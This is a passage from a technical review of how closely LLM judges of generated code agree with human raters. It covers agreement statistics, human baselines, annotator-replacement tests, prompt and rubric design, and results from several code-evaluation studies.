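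This happens in real data, though less dramatically. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge choose the best of four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but the correlation within a prompt was only 0.27. The judge's choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, partly because it scored replies one at a time on a coarse scale, which left 67% of the comparisons between replies tied. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of improvement captured from 21% to 61%. Although the study used chatbot replies rather than code, the same arithmetic applies to a tool that generates several solutions and shows the developer one, so a team planning that use should calculate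 agreement within problems.

The third way to get a flattering figure is to count near misses as agreement. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) used GPT-3.5 to score the quality of generated code on a ten-point scale and compared its scores with one human annotator's on 200 problems. Linear weighted kappa was 0.38 when scores up to one point apart counted as agreement, 0.55 with a tolerance of two points and 0.64 with three. On the verbal scale that Crupi and colleagues use, widening the tolerance from one point to three moves the same scores from "fair" to "substantial" agreement.

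Sivapiran and Uddin do not explain how they combined the tolerance with kappa, which already gives partial credit for near misses. If they counted a near miss as an exact match, kappa no longer corrects properly for chance. Two raters who picked scores from 1 to 10 at random would get a linear weighted kappa of 0.05 with a one-point tolerance and 0.28 with a three-point tolerance. A wide tolerance also hides differences between judges. GPT-3.5 was ahead of Claude 3 Haiku by 0.13 with a one-point tolerance but by only 0.01 with three points. I would put most weight on the strictest figure, 0.38, but it is hard to interpret because there was no second annotator, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

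### People as the yardstick

Whether a kappa of 0.46 is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same items. In *Judge's Verdict*, people's average kappa with each other was 0.80, so a judge at 0.46 would be far behind. For the passages of Cold War advice, human agreement was 0.27 before Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions, so 0.46 would have been impressive.

Low agreement among human raters can also mean that the labels are unreliable. For a second experiment, on written summaries of code, Crupi and colleagues considered using an existing dataset with ratings from 226 developers, but alpha for how well a summary covered the code was only about 0.2. They instead collected new ratings, with clear guidelines and three people per summary, and alpha for the same quality rose to 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The summaries were also new, so the guidelines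 may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a judge that disagreed with the old ratings might well have been right.

Agreement between people is easy to misuse as a benchmark for the judge when several people's labels have been merged into one. Suppose three developers and a judge each give the correct yes-or-no label 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of snippets, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The developers' majority vote is right 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, and the judge agrees with that vote on 74% of snippets. Comparing 74% with 68% would make the judge look better than the developers, although all four are equally accurate. Each developer agrees with the majority on 84% of snippets, because their own vote is part of it, so comparing the judge's 74% with that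 figure would make the judge look worse than it is.

Chi and colleagues warn about this in their study of emotional support. On endorsement, their two experts reached a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other, while two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two at 0.40, that expert should score about 0.48 against their average, so averaging explains only part of the judges' apparent lead. The rest could easily be noise, since the 95% interval for the experts' own agreement ran from 0.04 to 0.64. On comforting, the experts reached 0.80 with each other, so a third expert should score about 0.84 against their average. The judges scored only 0.67 and 0.72.

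A fair comparison holds out one person at a time and measures both that person and the judge against everyone else.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a pass-or-fail test. It needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

1. Hold out one person. For each snippet, calculate how well the judge's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the held-out person's label does. For yes-or-no labels this is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical grades it is based on the distance from the others' grades.
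2. Count the snippets on which the judge does at least as well as the held-out person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's rate, because a judge is so much cheaper. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this with each person held out, and tighten the threshold for significance to allow for running several tests.
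5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Under these rules, the best possible judge always predicts the majority label, or the average for numerical grades, and no individual can do better on any snippet. The test therefore favours a judge that predicts the consensus over one that behaves like a typical developer.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance at 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students or trained workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts are expensive and hard to find, so replacing them saves more and justifies a larger loss of quality. Crowd workers are cheap and often unreliable, so a judge should have to come closer to their quality.

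The allowance depends on how a team classes its labellers, and it can decide the result. Suppose that with one developer held out, the judge matches the other two better than that developer does on 10 of 100 snippets, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge's rate is 85% and the developer's is 90%, a gap of five points with a standard error of about five. If the result is the same whichever developer is held out, the judge passes comfortably with an allowance of 0.2, passes narrowly with 0.15 and fails with 0.1. It is unclear which allowance fits professional programmers who have never practised with the rating scale. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance a team can justify, and advise a smaller one when people agree poorly. A team should at least choose the allowance before seeing the results.

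Passing is also a weaker result than it sounds, because the allowance for experts means a judge can pass even when an expert does several points better.

When labels are skewed, a judge can also pass by always giving the most common one, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. In one dataset of summaries, the majority grade for consistency was 5 out of 5 on 89% of items, so a judge that always answered 5 would tie most of the time and pass. The same could happen with code from a strong model. If three experts all find the same 90 of 100 snippets useful and reject the other ten, a judge that calls everything useful ties on 90 and loses on ten. With an allowance of 0.2 it passes, although its kappa and specificity are both zero. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. Reporting specificity with the verdict would reveal this judge's failure too.

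The test also assumes that the same people label all the items, which is rare when many developers each rate a few snippets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and checks how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so the panel's alpha may fall from 0.80 to 0.78, or from 0.30 to 0.23.

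The newer test is strictest where people agree most, while the older one gives the judge its largest allowance when it is compared with reliable experts. Omar and colleagues want to protect label quality on clear-cut tasks, and Calderon and colleagues want to account for the cost of labels. For usefulness ratings, the newer rule seems easier to defend because it uses measured disagreement rather than a description of the annotators. However, noisy labels make it lenient. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the people share.

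### Comparing two groups of labellers

Since practice and guidelines can change how people label, a team may want to know whether its judge labels more like trained people or untrained ones. At least two people from each group must label every snippet independently. This gives five figures: agreement within each group, agreement between the groups, and the judge's agreement with each group. All five should use the same coefficient and compare individuals with individuals, or averages over equal numbers of people. The table shows what the most informative patterns in these figures would suggest.

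| Within trained | Within untrained | Trained with untrained | Judge with trained | Judge with untrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | High | The snippets are clear, and either group's labels will do for similar code |
| High | Low | Low | High | Low | Untrained labels are noisy, and the judge applies the guidelines much as trained people do |
| High | High | Low | High | Low | The groups have different standards, and the judge follows the trained one |
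| High | High | Low | Low | High | The groups have different standards, and the judge follows the untrained one |
| High | High | High | Low | Low | The judge makes mistakes of its own |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | The guidelines or the snippets leave the answer open |

When trained and untrained raters have different standards, which one the judge should match depends on what the team wants to predict. Untrained programmers may be the better guide to whether developers will accept a suggestion at a glance. But if the team wants to know whether developers will still be glad of the code a week later, a judge that shares the untrained standard is worrying, because it may also share untrained programmers' blind spots. It would still do very well in a validation that used only cheap labels from those programmers.

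The second and third patterns look similar but have different consequences. Noise in untrained raters' labels limits how well anything can agree with them. In Chi and colleagues' study, members of the public had an ICC of 0.08 on endorsement. Even a judge that knew the public's true average opinion of every reply would correlate at only about 0.28 with one person's ratings, or 0.45 with the average of three. The two LLM judges scored 0.34 and 0.40 against the public's average, not far below the 0.45 limit. Those low figures are therefore poor evidence that the judges and the public had different standards. Collecting more untrained raters' labels per item would help to settle whether they did.

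Pooling labels from trained and untrained people hides how well the judge agrees with each group. Suppose a judge matches 60% of trained labels and 90% of untrained ones, and each snippet has one trained and three untrained labels. The pooled agreement is 82.5%, the same as for a judge that matches 82.5% of each group's labels. Taking a majority vote is worse, because three untrained labellers who agree always outvote the trained one. If the team hires more untrained labellers for the next round, pooled agreement also rises, which makes the judge seem to have improved.

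Omar and colleagues found an example of this in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. They divided its annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed their test on the pooled labels, but only one passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators. This may reflect a real mismatch, but a judge can also fail this kind of test because a group supplied too few labels to rule out a mismatch. Human agreement on this dataset was also low, at 0.20.

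A variant of the alternative annotator test suits the comparison between trained and untrained labellers well. Calderon and colleagues designed it for teams with a single expert, whose labels serve as the reference. It checks whether the judge matches the expert better than non-experts do, again with an allowance for cost. With a trained labeller in the expert's place, the test can help with a decision many teams face: whether to give the remaining snippets to the judge or to more untrained people. A judge could pass this version and still agree with the trained labeller much less than a second trained labeller would, so agreement between trained labellers remains worth measuring even when a team can't hire more of them.

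## How the judge is told what usefulness means

A labeller who is unsure what counts as "a slight change" can ask a colleague, but an LLM judge has only its prompt. When its ratings differ from developers' ratings, the cause may therefore be unclear instructions rather than a poor understanding of code. Rewriting a prompt is also much easier than retraining labellers, so it is an obvious first thing to try.

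### An early judge of usefulness

Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, had GPT-3.5 grade the one-line Python answers that Evtikhiev and Sokolov's developers had already graded. The model is long out of date, but the prompt is short and shows what a judge needs to know. It has four parts:

1. A task instruction tells the model to rate the snippet on one measure only and to read the instructions carefully. It doesn't assign a role, such as senior developer. Zhuo adapted it from G-Eval, a judge for ordinary prose, and it still includes a request to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a person.
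2. A usefulness scale runs from 0 to 4, with descriptions copied almost word for word from those the human graders had.
3. Three evaluation steps follow. The model should identify what the problem requires, check the snippet against those requirements and the scale, and assign a score.
4. The problem and the code come last, with a reference solution in some versions.

Zhuo set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0, so the judge should give the same snippet the same score each time. G-Eval instead combines repeated scores into a weighted average. A single score takes less computation, but a whole number from 0 to 4 can't distinguish a snippet that barely earns a 3 from one that almost earns a 4, so ties are likely.

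Giving the judge the graders' scale means it works from the same wording as the people, but that wording leaves some questions open. For example, it doesn't specify whether an easily repaired line deserves a lower grade because its fault is easy to miss, as with the line that deletes zeros along with None. Developers will answer this differently, and averaging their grades partly cancels out the differences, but it can't cancel out the error of a judge that answers the same way every time.

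Zhuo's program then turns the judge's reply into a number. It first tries to read the whole reply as an integer. If that fails, it looks for numbers in any sentence that contains "usefulness" or "score" and takes the most common one. If it finds none, it records a 0 when the reply contains "N/A" and a 1 otherwise. It also records a 0 if it runs into an error. The search recognizes a number only when no punctuation is attached to it, so the program would record a 1 for a reply such as "Usefulness: 3, since only the bracket is wrong".

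A formatting failure therefore counts as nearly useless code. If this happened to 5% of replies about snippets that deserved a 3, the average score for those snippets would fall by 0.1, and readers couldn't tell why from the scores alone. It is safer to treat unreadable replies as missing and report how many there were. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), which uses one set of criteria for either 1–5 scores or choices between two answers, reports invalid replies and ties separately and never converts them into a choice.

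### What improved the early judge

The strongest competitor to Zhuo's ICE-Score was *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023), which measures how similar generated code is to a reference solution. It uses a small language model to represent each word or symbol of code as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding code, then matches each item in the generated code with the most similar item in the reference. This lets it detect some similarity between `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5`, which share almost no text. Unlike ICE-Score, it always needs a reference solution.

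The table gives Kendall's τ between each method's scores and the human grades. The first column averages the coefficients for individual problems, and the second pools all the snippets. (Zhuo's text calls 0.556 and 0.546 Spearman correlations, but the paper's tables list them as Kendall's τ.)

| Method | τ within problems | τ pooled |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore, best variant | 0.505 | 0.464 |
| ICE-Score with GPT-3.5 | 0.556 | 0.546 |
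| – with a reference solution | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| – with step-by-step reasoning | 0.561 | 0.579 |
| – with both | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| ICE-Score with GPT-4 | 0.612 | 0.592 |
| – with a reference solution | 0.592 | 0.632 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.556 means that ICE-Score put about 78% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 75% for CodeBERTScore. The lead is small, but ICE-Score achieved it without being given a correct solution. On Pearson's r within problems, the two were nearly equal, at 0.613 and 0.609.

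Zhou and colleagues report better figures for their own measure, CodeBERTScore, on the same human grades, with a Pearson correlation of 0.674 and a Spearman correlation of 0.662. The basic ICE-Score's pooled results are lower, at 0.649 and 0.635. But the two papers must have calculated some things differently, because ChrF is a fixed formula and its Pearson correlation is 0.635 in one and at most 0.592 in the other. Kendall's τ within problems is safer to compare, since CodeBERTScore leads ChrF by 0.047 on it in both papers.

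Both papers also say that people graded 2,860 snippets, which they describe as five models' answers to 472 problems. That would make only 2,360. The other 500 were the reference answers that Evtikhiev and Sokolov had mixed in. Including them in the correlations would particularly affect CodeBERTScore, which gives the maximum score to any snippet identical to its reference.

Giving GPT-3.5 a reference solution made almost no difference. Zhuo suggests that the references weren't ideal, since the graders gave them an average of 3.4 out of 4. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, by ending the prompt with "Step-by-step Evaluation:", raised the pooled figure by 0.033 but the figure within problems by only 0.005. It seems to have helped the judge apply the scale more evenly across problems, but it did little to help it choose between solutions to the same problem. GPT-4 with the plain prompt beat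 GPT-3.5 with any prompt, so the model mattered more than these changes in wording.

The smallest differences in the table may be noise, because each snippet had few human grades and the within-problem figures depend on ranking just five model-written snippets.

Zhuo reports only correlations, so the table doesn't show whether the judge's scores were too high. This would have been easy to check by comparing them with the human ratings, since both used the same scale.

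### Rewording the scale to suit the model

Zhuo gave a model a scale written for people. Farchi and colleagues at IBM started with one scale for both people and the model, then adapted it to the model.

They first define usefulness for the task. They decided that a useful summary of a program is correct, specific to the code and concise. They then describe each point on a scale from 1 to 7 and give the descriptions to both the human labellers and the judge. The two usefulness scales they print cover summaries and explanations of code, not code itself. A summary counts as useful if it scores at least 5. An explanation counts as useful if it scores at least 4, which means it lacks critical details but still lets an experienced programmer grasp the program's general structure. An explanation gets a 7 only if it lets a novice easily understand and maintain the code.

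Descriptions like these leave room for interpretation. In one of the IBM experiments, two judges used a seven-point scale to rate how similar two summaries of the same program were. Both gave every one of about 230 pairs at least a 4, the cut-off for calling them similar. But one judge gave 71% of the pairs a 6 or 7, while the other gave only 42% those scores. With a cut-off of 6, the two judges would produce very different results.

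Farchi and colleagues also expect judges to diverge from people, and suggest two ways to find out how a judge interprets the scale. The first is to ask the judge for reasons with each score, which often reveal what it rewards and the terms it uses. The second is to show the judge an ideal answer and ask why it deserves a 7, then repeat this with other good and bad examples. The team then rewrites the scale using the categories and terms from the judge's answers, so that the wording suits that model.

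Revising a scale's wording after reading the judge's reasons could work well for generated code. Suppose the scale gives a 6 to code that "needs a minor correction", and the judge's reasons show that it treats every syntax error as major. The team could change the description to "a developer can fix it by editing one line", which states more precisely what people meant.

If the judge's explanation is that an ideal solution deserves a 7 for its thorough comments and error handling, the team might add both to the description of a 7. The judge may then score more consistently, but it will also mark down a bare one-line answer that a developer would paste in without hesitation.

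Both exercises consult only the model, so they can't show whether a new description clarifies the standard or changes it. The explanations may also be unreliable, because a model told that an answer is ideal will probably find reasons to praise it, whether or not those reasons normally affect its scores. A team could test this by presenting a mediocre answer as ideal. If the judge praises the same qualities, its explanations don't reliably show how it scores.

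Another risk is that labellers who also receive the reworded scale will start to mark down uncommented code because the scale requires it. Agreement with the judge would rise, but only because the labellers' ratings had moved towards the model's.

Farchi and colleagues do not report testing a reworded scale against human ratings. They call the judge "only a proxy" and advise people to keep reviewing random samples of 20 to 30 outputs. Such reviews would expose a judge that had gone badly wrong, but a moderate shift in the standard could easily go unnoticed, because with 25 outputs and 80% agreement the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

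A safer version of the procedure would reword only the judge's copy of the scale and leave the labellers' copy unchanged. The team could discard the worst rewordings without new labels by checking whether the judge, using each one, ranks deliberately damaged code below the original. It would then test the rest on human-labelled snippets that it had not used for the rewording.

### A score, a choice or a checklist

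A team also has to choose the form of the judge's answer. The main options differ in what the judge must do and in how they tend to fail.

| Format | What the judge has to do | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | Apply the same standard to every snippet | It may be too strict or too generous throughout, and many snippets get the same score |
| Pairwise preference | Decide which of two snippets is better | The answer doesn't show whether either is useful, and it can depend on which snippet comes first |
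| Rubric | Check one criterion at a time | The list may omit what matters to developers or give trivial points too much weight |

The evidence favours having a judge compare two solutions directly to pick the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing tests. One answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. Judges picked the right answer more often when they compared the two than when they scored each separately, typically from 1 to 5, with the higher score taken as the judge's pick.

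The labels in that benchmark came from automatic checks such as unit tests, so the result concerns functional correctness. Jiang and colleagues also discarded any problem for which they had only right or only wrong answers. The benchmark included no pairs of two flawed drafts or two working ones, although developers often have to choose between such drafts.

Jiang and colleagues also found that judges did better when shown a model's full reply, including comments and reasoning, than when shown only the code. Whether to include this material in a usefulness prompt depends on what the developer will see. A clear explanation can make code easier to use but can also make bad code look convincing.

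A finer scale may not prevent a pointwise judge from giving ties. Landesberg's pointwise judge could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but its frequent ties suggest that it used only a few of those scores.

Pairwise preferences don't show how much of a large batch of unread code developers could use, because the better of two snippets may still be useless. A team could compare every snippet with an example that developers consider only just useful. This would turn each preference into a yes-or-no rating, but a single example can't represent "just useful" for every kind of task. Pointwise ratings measure the usable share more directly, provided that the team has checked the level of the scores as well as their order.

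Rubrics make it easier to see why a judge reached its verdict, but the answers still have to add up to something sensible. Take the two attempts to remove None values from a dictionary, and four reasonable criteria:

| Criterion | `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))` | `list(d.values())` |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as written | No | Yes |
| Removes None | Yes | No |
| Keeps the keys | Yes | No |
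| Keeps zeros and empty strings | No | Yes |

Each attempt meets two of the four criteria, so a rubric that counts the criteria met gives both the same score, although only the first attempt is worth repairing. All four answers are correct for both attempts, but the rubric wrongly gives a stray bracket the same weight as the loss of every key.

### Criteria and guidance drawn from disagreements

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem on a large scale in *CriterAlign*. They used BigCodeReward, a collection of human choices between pairs of AI-written programs for tasks such as web pages, games and scientific calculations. People preferred the first program in 45.0% of the test pairs, the second in 43.4% and neither in 11.6%. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read screenshots as well as code.

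When the judge chose between two programs in one step, it matched people 60.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then tried several existing rubric methods, in which a model writes criteria for the task and the judge scores each program separately against them. These matched people only 47.5% to 55.0% of the time, while always picking the first program would have matched them 45.0% of the time. When they changed the best of these methods so that the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion, agreement rose to 61.8%, only 1.4 points above the one-step judge. Separate scoring had evidently hurt the rubric methods more than bad criteria had.

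The full CriterAlign method builds on these direct comparisons:

1. A model writes criteria for the two programs at hand.
2. For each criterion, the judge picks the better program, declares a tie or answers that the evidence is insufficient.
3. If the result is a tie, a model tries to split the criterion into up to two narrower ones, and the judge compares the programs again.
4. The judge repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the method discards any verdict that changes.
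5. The judge reads the remaining verdicts and makes a final choice. It doesn't simply count them, because one serious error can outweigh several advantages in style.

The prompts for writing criteria, comparing programs and making the final choice also contain guidance about how people choose. Li and colleagues developed this guidance from a random fifth of the data, roughly 950 pairs, which they set aside for the purpose. They ran the one-step judge on these pairs and recorded its choices and reasons. They had people's votes and some labels for particular aspects of the programs, but no written reasons, so they used a model to guess why people voted as they did. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to summarize the recurring differences between people and the judge, such as qualities that people cared about and the judge overlooked. This produced some general advice and separate advice for each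 type of task.

In the IBM procedure, Farchi and colleagues prompt the judge to say which qualities matter and adjust the wording to suit the model. Li and colleagues instead look for disagreements between the judge and people, then adjust the judge to agree more closely with people. Other work uses criteria only for diagnosis. For example, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) measures which qualities developers and judges weigh differently.

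With everything included, the judge agreed with people on 66.3% of 3,785 pairs, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. With that many pairs, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If the judge used "first", "second" and "neither" as often as people did, kappa would have risen from about 0.34 to 0.43. The judge still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs.

Most of the gain is possible without CriterAlign's elaborate procedure, which generated about 20 criteria per pair and had the judge consider each of them in both orders. Adding the guidance to the one-step judge raised its agreement to 64.4%, while the criteria without the guidance reached 62.2%. For a team with a large volume of code, using the guidance alone is probably the better choice.

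The guidance also helped other judges. Kimi-VL-A3B, the weakest model tested, rose from 46.5% to 60.7% with the full method. The guidance doesn't have to come from a stronger model. When Qwen wrote its own, the full method reached 65.2%, 1.1 points less than with Claude's version.

Li and colleagues tested the guidance on 3,785 pairs that had not contributed to it. But the split was random, so these pairs came from the same collection as those used to develop the guidance and covered the same kinds of task. They also used the test pairs to compare versions of the method, which may have favoured design choices that suited those pairs.

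WebDevJudge, a separate collection of human preferences about web development, provided a tougher test of the same guidance. There, the guidance raised the one-step judge from 65.0% to 67.7%, a gain of 2.7 points compared with 4.0 on the original collection. It raised the full method only from 68.0% to 68.7%. Some of the guidance therefore applies elsewhere, but a team working on, say, database code would do better to derive guidance from its own developers' ratings. The team would need enough ratings to set some aside for testing, since snippets used to derive the guidance can't test it fairly.

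Criteria let people inspect a judge's reasons and find mistakes in them, as one example in the paper shows. The task was to write a C++ program that displays Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces an irregular triangular pattern. The one-step judge preferred the first program because it was simpler. CriterAlign preferred the second, and the published criteria list its strengths as good use of colour, a stable layout and consistent treatment of the cells at the edges. They also list letting users change the settings at run time, although Li and colleagues point out that neither program really does this.

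A much bigger difference, missing from both these criteria and the accompanying discussion, is that only the second program applies Rule 30 correctly. The rule specifies a cell's next state for each of the eight possible patterns formed by the cell and its two neighbours. The first program gets three of the eight wrong, so from a single live cell it draws one diagonal line instead of a triangle.

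CriterAlign picked the right program here, but a case like this could easily produce bad guidance. Suppose people voted for the second program because it worked, but a model attributed their votes to its colours. The guidance would then lead the judge to reward colour in programs that nobody had checked.

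## How closely judges match human ratings of code

Published agreement between LLM judges and human raters ranges from barely better than chance to about as high as agreement between two engineers. Some of that variation comes from differences in how good the judges are. Much of the rest depends on what the researchers asked people to rate, which code they picked, and whether they compared the judge with one person or with the average of several people's ratings.

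### Ratings close to usefulness

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had small code models write functions, translate programs between languages and summarize code. Two people graded 150 outputs for each task from 1 to 5. They scored two separate qualities first, then gave an overall grade that is close to a rating of usefulness, where 1 or 2 meant practically useless and 3 or 4 meant flawed but sensible. The researchers averaged the two people's grades and compared them with those of several LLM judges. The best judges ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024 and now dated.

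For writing functions, DeepSeek-V2.5 matched human ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.685. METEOR, which scores an output by the words it shares with a reference answer, reached 0.656. METEOR was slightly ahead on Spearman's rank correlation, 0.671 to 0.664, but with 150 functions neither difference means much. A tie is still a decent result for the judge, because it worked without the reference answer that METEOR needs.

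On the other two tasks, judges and text-similarity scores clearly differed. In translation, the best judge reached 0.81 and the best text-similarity score only 0.34, probably because a correct translation can look quite unlike the reference. In summarization, the judges did worse than text similarity (0.26 to 0.47). Many summaries explained the code step by step, which the task didn't call for, and judges tended to reward this. GPT-4o gave one such summary a 5, while the two human raters' average was 2.75. No model was the best judge on every task. GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V2.5 on translation (0.79 to 0.70) but lost to it on functions (0.57 to 0.69), so a good result on a similar task is a poor reason to choose a judge.

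Wang and colleagues call the results for translation and functions near-human. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.86 for translation and 0.80 for functions, but the judge was compared with their average, which is easier to match. A third person as consistent as the first two should correlate with that average at about 0.89 and 0.84. The judge came fairly close to this on translation but fell well short on functions.

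The functions came from real GitHub projects and relied on other code in those projects. In a first attempt, the models used that other code so badly that people could hardly score their output meaningfully. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to functions with at most five such dependencies and supplied a short description of each. The correlation between judge and human ratings may not hold for functions that depend more on the rest of a project.

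The same judges did poorly when asked to choose between two functions or declare a tie. The most accurate one matched people on 55% of pairs, where guessing would match 33%. When the two functions swapped places in the prompt, it gave the same answer only 15% of the time. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that direct comparison worked better than separate scores, but each of their pairs had one right and one wrong answer. About a third of the pairs that Wang and colleagues used were ties according to people's grades.

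A judge of code completions did better. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on completing code at a developer's cursor. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each completion up to five points each for relevance to the surrounding code and helpfulness. The researchers tuned its prompt on 10,000 real completions, keeping the criteria that best separated completions that developers had accepted, edited and rejected. No other study in this section used records of what developers did with generated code.

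Three people scored 450 further completions. Their intraclass correlation, calculated to ignore differences in leniency, was 0.76, and the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with their average. A fourth person who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.83 with that average, so the judge ranked completions nearly as well as another annotator would have.

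The judge and the average human score differed by more than two points on 50 completions, or 11%. Kumarappan and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

| Direction | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judge too high | 19 | The code looked right but had a subtle logical error, such as a boundary that was off by one |
| Judge too high | 12 | The code did more than the task required, which the judge rewarded and people marked down |
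| Judge too low | 13 | A comment was short but accurate, and the judge wanted fuller documentation |
| Judge too low | 6 | The code was correct but written in an unusual style |

The 11% figure mixes matters of taste, such as a missing documentation tag, with mistakes that matter much more to developers, such as a subtle logical error.

The scores the judge went on to give have larger problems. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions never passed their tests and had a text similarity of 0.00 to the reference answers, yet the judge gave them an average of 9.26 out of 10. Even bad C# usually shares brackets and keywords with a correct answer, so something probably went wrong in handling the completions. Either the judge scored different text from the other measures, or it gave high scores to worthless output. The validation sample was unlikely to catch this because it contained only 75 C# completions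 from nine models, or about eight per model if the researchers sampled evenly.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are also odd. It passed 45% of its tests in both C++ and JavaScript, but the judge gave it 9.70 for C++ and 5.42 for JavaScript. Usefulness can differ between languages even when correctness doesn't, but a gap this wide needs checking. The researchers could do a rough check with the 450 human scores by comparing each model's average human and judge scores, in addition to calculating correlations across all completions.

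### Small corrections and short answers

In *FLOWSTEP*, Huang, Lin and Kashiwa (2026) studied shell commands for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. They sampled 350 generated commands that didn't exactly match the developer's original. Two of the researchers labelled each command as correct, almost correct or incorrect, where "almost correct" meant that a minor change would make it fully usable. Together, "correct" and "almost correct" come close to the IBM definition of usefulness.

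The two human raters agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 before they settled their differences. A third person decided the last 18 cases. The best of the five LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached an alpha of 0.70 against the final labels. The true gap between this judge and a careful person is probably wider than 0.12, because settled labels are less noisy than one person's. Huang and colleagues also tried each judge with an example in the prompt, which helped two and hurt three.

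Most disagreements involved the "almost correct" label, which the Claude models and GPT-4.1 often gave to commands that people considered correct. These disagreements would not matter to a team that counts both labels as useful, so it should merge the two labels and recalculate agreement.

ROUGE, which measures how much wording a command shares with the original in the same order, had a Spearman correlation of 0.692 with the human labels. The best judge reached 0.703, but eight of the ten combinations of judge and prompt did worse than ROUGE. For ranking short commands with a known good answer, a judge offers little advantage over ROUGE. However, people can interpret a judge's label directly, whereas a ROUGE score needs a cut-off.

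A judge can also combine several methods. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built SWE-Judge, which prompts GPT-4o mini to assess code in five ways:

1. It scores the code directly, with or without a reference solution.
2. It reconsiders its first score and the reasons for it.
3. It decides whether the code is equivalent to the reference.
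4. It writes tests and predicts, without running them, whether the code would pass.
5. It lists the essential properties of the reference and looks for them in the code.

SWE-Judge's methods can form 57 combinations of two or more, counting both versions of the direct score. SWE-Judge tests every combination on ten human-labelled examples, selects the one whose scores correlate best with the human labels, and averages the scores from the methods in that combination. Ten examples are very few for choosing among 57 candidates. On the Hearthstone card programs, averaging all the methods gave slightly higher Pearson and Spearman correlations than the selected combination.

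On the one-line Python answers that Evtikhiev and Sokolov's developers graded, SWE-Judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.30 for Zhuo's ICE-Score. But the two methods ranked the answers about equally well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.60 for SWE-Judge and 0.59 for ICE-Score. A few scores far outside the scale could explain the gap in Pearson correlation, because they weaken a linear fit but barely change the ranking. On 189 automatic bug fixes, SWE-Judge did better on every measure, with a τ of 0.78 against 0.42.

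One example shows what the extra methods can add. The task was to count the occurrences of "b" in a list, and the reference solution was `l.count('b')`. A model wrote `sum(a == 'b' for a in l)`, which gives the same result. Human raters and SWE-Judge both gave it 4 out of 4, but ICE-Score gave it a 2.

### Verdicts on correctness

Older judges were poor at deciding whether functions worked. Crupi and colleagues tried eight on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, and the best overall, GPT-4-turbo, had kappas of only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The labels came from tests, so the researchers first dropped 59 of the 460 problems because their own reference solutions failed, and another 27 because an empty or dummy function could pass their tests.

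The low kappas don't seem to result from showing the judge a single function without the rest of the project. The results barely changed when Crupi and colleagues kept only functions that depend on nothing outside the standard library. They also examined a sample of wrong verdicts from all eight judges. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge missed a bug, such as the absence of a null check that the description asked for. Another 27% were due mainly to an ambiguous description. In a third of the wrong rejections, the judge cited faults that didn't exist, such as statements that weren't in the function.

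In another experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They made two variants of each function, one with a bug inserted and one rewritten to behave the same way. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy variants. However, GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, so some of its apparent skill at finding bugs came from a tendency to reject altered code.

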